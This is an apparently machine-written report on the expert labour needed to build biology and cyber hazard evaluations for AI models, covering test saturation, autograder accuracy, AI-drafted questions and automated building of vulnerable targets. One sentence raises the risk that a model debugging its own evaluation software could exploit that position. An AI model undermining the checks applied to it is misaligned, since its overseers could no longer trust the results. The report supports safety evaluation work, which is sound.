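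Little direct evidence exists about recruits who write questions. The closest comparison is a group of science fellows who first joined Anthropic's red-teaming with Mythos 5.1. They followed instructions similar to the experts', but graders rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers from the model. Across the exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Replacing scarce specialists with capable newcomers may therefore shorten a project but make its results less informative.

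### Which bottleneck matters most

This ranking orders the bottlenecks by how many weeks each could plausibly add to the worked case or prevent a commissioner from saving. The weeks overlap, so they can't be summed.

| Bottleneck | Approximate effect | Strength of evidence | What money can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists have other jobs | 25 weeks saved if they double their hours | Fairly good | Remove much of it, through higher pay and longer contracts |
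| The same small pool writes, checks and pilots | Up to 25 weeks, if one topic has no spare specialists | Moderate, since nobody has counted the pool | Little during one project |
| Secrecy and clearance | 15 weeks if everyone needs clearance | Good where clearance applies | Little, although an early start helps |
| Steps must follow one another | At least eight weeks with weekly handovers | Certain in principle, weak on length | Shorten the waits, but not remove the steps |
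| New recruits need training and closer review | About four weeks | Weak | Pay for most of it |
| Pilots send questions back | About three weeks per round | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often | Shorten each round |

The order depends on the project. For a classified evaluation, clearance would probably come first. For a set on a single common laboratory method, the size of the pool might not matter.

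### Questions that age while specialists write them

A slow project also risks delivering questions that newer models can easily answer. In early 2023, models mostly scored below expert level on public biology question sets. By June 2025, Ho and Berg found that models scored well above experts and close to full marks on most of them. In December 2025, Cai described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated", including some that SecureBio had not built. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard partly to detect saturation.

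Choosing questions because current models fail them makes the problem worse. Suppose a project keeps only 300 questions that today's best model can't answer, and every four months a new model answers a quarter of those that remain. If the project takes 64 weeks, three new models will have come out by the end and about 127 questions will still be unsolved. If it takes 39 weeks, about 169 will be unsolved, and if it takes 26 weeks, 225. If the whole set takes 4,950 hours of work, that is 39 hours per unsolved question on the 64-week schedule and 22 on the 26-week schedule.

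A hazard evaluation does not have to select questions this way, because questions that models can already answer reveal existing dangers. But a commissioner who wants warning of the next advance also needs harder questions, which become outdated in this way.

A test can stop being useful long before models get full marks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts average 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the test can no longer show that a model is less capable than the experts. It also doesn't reliably separate the newest models. After Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. With the older software, Opus 5 had scored higher, 59% to 56%. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful.

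Cyber tests have become outdated in the same way. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could solve almost every Cybench challenge within 30 attempts and 66% of the tasks in CyberGym at the first attempt. In the model's system card, Anthropic said that it considered all its cyber evaluations saturated and could no longer use them to track progress. It also warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons might soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime".

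Four months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it regarded automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and relied heavily on reports from red-teamers. These system cards cover only one developer, but they show how saturation can add labour, since a panel of experts has to work on each new model. Anthropic now reserves the right to skip its most laborious studies for models that are no more advanced than earlier ones.

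Work on a test can also be wasted before any model has beaten it. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio evaluation about the screening of DNA orders, although Mythos 5.1 met all the evaluation's criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the scores reliably predict whether a design would work biologically, because the marking can reject valid designs and accept useless ones. More specialists at the start might have noticed this, but a faster schedule would not have helped.

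### Answers that no expert has

Harder questions stay useful longer but are more difficult to check. SecureBio's World Class Biology set covers problems whose solutions often depend on unpublished insights, and experts score under 15% on it. At a 15% success rate, three validators would all fail a sound question 61% of the time, so they have to check the author's reasoning instead of relying on their own answers. This is difficult because the author may be the only person who has seen the experiment behind the question.

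Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, expects this method to stop working once models outperform the best scientists. Experts could then no longer write the correct answers, and hiring more of them with a bigger budget would not produce answers that none of them knows.

He suggests testing models on predictions that an experiment can settle. One of Anthropic's current evaluations does something similar. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and models predict which ones will assemble correctly. Nobody has to know the answers beforehand, because laboratory measurements provide them. Money can buy more experiments, but cells still take days to grow, and hiring more biologists won't make them grow faster.

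Experiments also can't mark everything because, as Donoughe points out, the value of a new idea, theory or research direction may become clear only much later. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold rests partly on the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, so experiments would be a poor substitute for the expert opinions that now matter most.

### How much of the delay is a matter of budget

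SecureBio's growth is the best evidence that more funding helps. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the group tripled its staff in 2025, which let it run several large projects at once. It also won a multi-year grant and government work in the United States and Europe, and began licensing its evaluations to several developers. The group produced question sets on virology, molecular biology and human pathogens, and two sets of agent tasks. But completing more projects per year doesn't mean each one takes less time, and the review gives no dates for individual projects.

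Pooled funding could save specialists' time as well as money. If five developers each commissioned their own version of the worked case, they would need 155 person-months from the same small group of experts, while a shared set would need 31. Such cooperation is possible, since the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several leading developers, helped to fund the Virology Capabilities Test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that a government or outside evaluator provide standard tests of biological models, and that research grants include money reserved for testing. But one leak or faulty answer key would affect every developer that relied on the shared set. SecureBio also keeps one of its agent evaluations for independent assessment instead of licensing it openly, so not every test can be shared this way.

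A permanent panel could shorten the 14 weeks, which adding specialists can't do. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), a call for bids that appeared on 22 April and closed on 9 May, shows the value of having experts ready. An organisation with experts already under contract could prepare a serious bid in those 17 days, but one that had to find them first would have struggled.

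Much of the work can also start before the model exists. Specialists can specify a threat, write questions and collect human scores without knowing which model will be tested. Dyno has given another of its tasks, on designing RNA sequences, to 57 people since 2018, apparently as part of its hiring. Anthropic therefore had their results for comparison immediately, whereas finding 57 such people for a new evaluation could take months. Ho and Berg suggest running the most demanding laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of before every release. Developers would then have recent evidence without rushing a study.

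Some of the remaining pressure comes from developers' own timetables. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6, partly because time was short, and that a model with harmful aims could exploit this, though it judged the risk to be low in that case. Hiring more engineers might have helped, but so would a later release date, which a developer can choose without finding more specialists.

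If a permanent panel removed the six weeks of recruiting and existing agreements cut legal review from four weeks to two, ten full-time specialists would finish the worked case in about 18 weeks instead of 64. This assumes that the ten cover every topic and that nobody needs a new clearance.

Keeping such a panel of ten full-time specialists would cost about $2.9 million a year at $150 an hour, and they could build nearly four sets of this size in that time. A commissioner who needs only one set a year would be paying for a lot of idle time, so the panel makes more sense if several developers or governments share it. Its members would also get used to one another's habits and assumptions, and the project would still need to pay outsiders to check their answers.

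## Ways to save expert time and what each gives up

A commissioner who can't find more specialists can try to use less of their time. Software can now mark answers, draft questions, look up results in laboratory data and build vulnerable systems for cyber tests, and projects can reuse one another's material. Specialists still have to check the result in each case, so the time saved depends on how much faster checking is than doing the work themselves.

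### Automated grading

Specialists need an estimated 100 hours to mark 300 open-ended answers by hand, and they have to repeat the work for every new model. An autograder, a language model that scores answers against a rubric, can do this marking with almost no specialist time. It does little to shorten the work of building the evaluation, because marking takes up hardly any of the 31 person-months in the worked biology case.

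RAND, a US research organisation, tested automated grading on laboratory protocols. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models explain how to perform common techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. In preliminary checks, their autograder scored the answers about as well as human experts using the same rubrics. They called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions, and wanted the rubrics to handle the order of steps better. A protocol with its steps in a useless order would get full marks under a rubric that checks only whether each step is present. The highest-scoring models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from 2023 and early 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

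In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND team used the same 48 biology items and treated the average grade from three biologists with doctorates as correct. The team's best autograder, GPT-4.1 with a single plain rubric, was wrong by an average of 12% of the scale. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology were wrong by 19%, but after the team allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The assistants took about four hours each, or five minutes per answer. The team estimates that the autograder cost less than a thousandth as much.

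The people compared with the autograder were not experts, so this was not the test Persaud's team had asked for. All 48 answers also came from one small model, Mistral-7B, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a strong model's. The size of the error also depended on which model did the grading. Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same rubric, was wrong by 26%. Asking it about one rubric point at a time cut this to about 16%, but the same change made GPT-4.1 slightly worse.

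### When an autograder ranks well but scores badly

An autograder used for safety decisions has to get the level of danger right as well as the order of the models. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to score 50 model answers for how useful they would be to an attacker. The autograder, GPT-4o mini, put the answers in roughly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means an identical order), but its average score was 60 out of 100, compared with the experts' 42. A developer that required extra safeguards at an average of 50 would make opposite decisions depending on whether it used the autograder's scores or the experts'.

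The autograder's error varies too much to be fixed by subtracting 18 points from every score. It came closest to the experts on the most harmful answers, so a flat correction would make those answers look too mild. It erred the other way when scoring how firmly models refused dangerous requests, rating them 24 points safer than the experts did. When scoring how useful answers would be to an attacker, it also rated those from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, about eight points higher than five other autograders did on average. For other developers' models, the difference was one to three points. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models, which is sensible but doesn't help a developer who has to compare scores with a fixed threshold.

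GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and some newer autograders do better. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI agents plan experiments, autograder scores for one skill, predictive reasoning, correlated with two experts' scores at 0.59 and 0.72. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.65. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to a cyber attack, averages the scores of three models from different developers. That average was within one point of a security expert's score on 98% of 60 checkpoints. The study used only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed.

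Other results are weaker. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts on shipping dangerous goods accepted only 74% and 71% of the assessments made by the autograder, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were reviewing its assessments, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had marked the answers themselves.

A commissioner therefore needs to test an autograder on its own items. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of turning written protocols into instructions for people and machines, experts from a pool of eight re-scored 30% of the models' responses. Two experts scored each response, without knowing which model had written it or what score the autograder had given it. For 300 answers, the same approach would take 180 markings and 15 hours of specialist time, compared with 100 hours for marking every answer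 four times. The check needs to be repeated for more capable models, because they may make mistakes that the autograder does not recognise.

### Drafting questions with AI

AI drafting shortens the writing stage. In *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), experts first picked out key facts from safety manuals by bodies such as the World Health Organization. GPT-4o turned the facts into multiple-choice questions, then replaced the weakest wrong options with more tempting ones. At least two experts independently reviewed each question and corrected errors and unclear options. When they disagreed, they discussed the question and checked the original manual. Five experts with three to eight years of research experience did most of the validation.

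The benchmark has 632 text-only questions, so reviewing each one twice takes at least 1,264 reviews. At an assumed ten minutes per review, that is 211 hours, or 1.3 person-months, not counting the 133 questions with images or the 3,128 open-ended tasks. GPT-4o could have produced ten times as many drafts for very little money, but the experts would have had to read them all.

Checking was also easier than it would be for most hazard evaluations, because reviewers could compare each answer with a manual. No manual covers an unpublished laboratory failure, so a validator has to work through the problem. The validator can't rely on fluent wording, because a language model can phrase a wrong answer as clearly as a right one.

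Whether AI drafting saves expert time depends on how many drafts survive. Suppose it cuts the specialist's drafting time in the worked biology case from four hours to 15 minutes per question. If half the drafts still survive, the total falls from 31 person-months to 17. If only a quarter survive, specialists review twice as many drafts and the total is 31 person-months again. At 71%, the rate for the AI-drafted questions in *TSNBench*, the total would be about 13. However, those questions were about computer networks, where answers are probably easier to look up than in practical virology.

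Questions drafted by a model may also favour that model. GPT-4o, which helped write the text-only questions, got the highest score on them, 87%. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence against this bias, because most models did about equally well on image questions from university courses and on those the project had generated. But with only 62 university questions and 71 generated ones, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

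For a hazard evaluation, the greater loss is probably tacit knowledge. A model trained mostly on published text tends to write textbook questions, and reviewers can correct a draft without noticing that practical problems are missing. A reasonable compromise is for the specialist to describe a failure from their own work in a few sentences and let the model write the question and the wrong options. This takes the specialist more than 15 minutes per question, but it keeps the practical knowledge that only they could supply.

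Zhou and colleagues also used an AI model, o3-mini, to mark the open-ended tasks, and found no mistakes when they checked more than 200 of its markings by hand. The marking was fairly easy because the model only had to decide whether an answer covered points in a reference answer. Preparing and reviewing those references took time, which offset part of the time saved on marking. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has no reference answers, so using a model to mark it would not bring the same benefit.

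### Laboratory data as the answer key

Existing measurements can replace both the answers specialists would write and the marking they would do. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposes small changes to a protein, and software looks up what happened when a laboratory made the same change. The answer key is 187,695 measurements from two public collections. Two computational biologists led the design of the scenarios, with some help from language models, and a third reviewed each one. They kept only scenarios for which good measurements already existed, which left 30.

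The saving on marking is large. The team tested 15 models on 30 scenarios with three wordings of the prompt and scored up to three designs each time, which makes as many as 4,050 designs in a single round of testing. Marking that many by hand, at five minutes each, would take 338 hours, or 2.1 person-months. Even a good specialist often could not tell by reading a design what a particular change would do.

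When the models worked without specialised biological software, 68% of their designs scored above the average measured change. This is good evidence that the models choose better than chance, but much weaker evidence about real danger, because a laboratory measurement of one protein does not show whether anyone could produce or use the result.

The method can test only what laboratories have already measured, and all the measurements concern single changes, so the benchmark cannot score a design that combines several. Planning, production and avoiding detection have no comparable data sets. Coverage is uneven even within protein design, where the two largest of the eight risk categories have six scenarios each and the smallest has one. Measurements were missing for about 16% of the designs that agents submitted after several rounds with the software, and the team estimated the effects of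 those designs by computer.

A model may also have memorised public measurements. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished ones for Anthropic's tests, which avoids this problem, but someone had to pay for the experiments. Specialists still have to design the scenarios, confirm that each measurement is a fair stand-in for the harm, and decide whether linking harmless-looking data to a harmful purpose creates an information hazard.

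### Building cyber targets automatically

Automation can save the most expert time where building a task takes much longer than checking it, as in cyber security. The CVE-Bench team took 5 to 24 hours per flaw by hand. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that do a similar job in 48 minutes on average. One agent gathers information about a publicly known flaw, another writes the task and its tests, and a third builds the system without seeing those tests. Other agents then confirm that the tests detect the flaw before it is repaired and not afterwards. The finished tasks measure whether an agent can repair the flaw, so evaluators would need to adapt them to measure attacks.

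To judge the quality, the team rebuilt 215 tasks that security experts had already made by hand. The agents' repairs worked in 95% of the experts' systems, but the agents' tests gave the expected result in only 55%. Luo and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to the agents' tests being stricter. That may be true, but they were assessing their own software.

The results on newer flaws are more useful for planning. Of 454 flaws published between May and December 2025, 66.2%, or about 300, passed a manual check. The failures may include tasks the software did not report as finished, so the error rate among those it did could be lower. If a specialist needed two hours to check each of the 454, each usable task would take about three specialist hours. Compared with 14.5 hours per flaw, the middle of CVE-Bench's range, automation would save time if each check took less than 9.6 hours.

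*NICE* (2026), another system for reproducing known flaws, succeeded without human help in 54.5% of 110 cases. Each attempt cost $0.73 on average, so failures were cheap. People still reviewed the automatically written recipes before adding them to the project's public archive.

Some larger pipelines rely on automatic checks. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes manual reconstruction of hundreds of flaws as infeasible, so coding agents rebuild the software and the project accepts only cases that pass two automatic tests. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a general-purpose Chinese model, sets out the checks in more detail:

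- ordinary inputs must work in both the vulnerable and the repaired version;
- an attack must trigger the flaw only in the vulnerable version;
- the scoring program must accept a known valid submission and reject a known invalid one.

When the task is to reproduce a flaw, the scoring program also runs the agent's own attack on both versions. BountyBench uses this safeguard for its finding tasks.

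The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes manual spot checks of office-type work but no human review of its cyber tasks. The developers built these tasks to train a model, and a few faulty ones among thousands may do little harm. In a hazard evaluation with 40 tasks, four faulty ones could change a release decision. Someone also has to decide what is safe to share. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which presents another automatic system, describes reviewing every demonstration attack for operational risk before release, with the option to withhold individual cases.

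Automatic building also affects which flaws the test includes. Luo's team favoured flaws with public patches or demonstrations and marked down those that needed special hardware or commercial software. Such a set is quick to build, but it leaves out many systems that real attackers target, and models are more likely to have seen the solutions. If agents can recreate a flaw from public information, they may also be fairly good at exploiting it, so the hardest cases are the most likely to be missing. These pipelines mostly produce individual targets, so specialists still have to design any realistic network.

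### Templates and shared item banks

A template lets a project reuse an item's structure and change the details. The yeast question could appear with a different dilution or growth time, and a specialist could check each variant in a few minutes. But a small change can alter the answer. If the new version used an instrument that counts cells individually, thick samples might cause a different fault or none. Variants of one template also overlap, so 20 of them add much less information than 20 separate questions.

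Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole evaluation. Their software works for any subject if someone supplies a question bank, test scenarios, open-ended prompts and a rubric. They assembled 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry by reusing public material. Writing that many would have cost nearly $190,000 at about $50 a question, the cost for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

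Many of the questions the team took from public sets were about general science. Only 304 (8%) concerned specific hazards, 265 in chemistry and 39 in biology. The ranking of the 12 models changed little when the team used only those 304, so general science questions may be adequate for comparing models, but they reveal less about whether a model could help with a particular step towards a weapon. The 200 open-ended prompts also came from public sets and included only 162 distinct prompts.

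Reused questions can quickly lose their value. In the team's cyber trial, all three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, scored at least 98.7% on 75 public multiple-choice questions. For biology, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing tasks no longer provide useful information, though a group of difficult ones still separates newer models from older ones. A shared bank would therefore need a steady supply of new, hard items, which a permanent expert panel could write.

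Training a model on tasks built from the same template as a test can weaken the test, even if no test items leak. Luo and colleagues used their software to generate both a 190-task test and more than 1,000 training tasks. Training a small open-weight model on worked solutions raised its score on the test from 5.3% to 35.8%. Some of the gain was real skill, because the model's score on a separate test of command-line work also rose, from 12.5% to 31.3%. But the first result alone does not show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the format. Developers now train models on large numbers of automatically built cyber tasks, so an evaluation built the same way may look very familiar to those models.

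Shared banks also spread mistakes and omissions. Everyone who used the original Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy inherited the biology questions whose options gave away the answer. Suppose each team of experts has a 20% chance of overlooking an important route to harm. If five developers each commissioned a separate evaluation and the teams' oversights were independent, the chance that all five missed it would be about one in 3,000, compared with one in five if they shared one bank. Experts with similar training overlook similar things, so the real benefit is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

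Developers could keep most of the saving if they shared the threat model, the software and a common set of items, and each commissioned a smaller private set from different specialists. The private sets could serve as holdouts for detecting leaks, and would give developers several chances to notice a threat that the shared work missed.

| Method | Stage it shortens | Expert work that remains | Main risk |
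|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grading | Marking open-ended answers, especially for each new model | Writing rubrics and re-marking a sample | Scores that rank models correctly but misjudge the danger |
| AI-drafted questions | Writing | Choosing practical problems and reviewing every draft | Textbook questions and plausible wrong answers |
| Existing laboratory data | Writing answers and marking | Designing scenarios, judging whether the data represent the harm, and checking for information hazards | Testing only what laboratories have measured, with answers that models may have memorised |
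| Automatic cyber building | Setting up targets, reproducing flaws and writing tests | Checking finished tasks, reviewing their risks and designing networks | A set dominated by well-documented flaws that are easy to reproduce |
| Templates and shared item banks | Specification, writing and software set-up | Checking variants and replacing leaked or outdated items | One leak, error or omission affects every developer |
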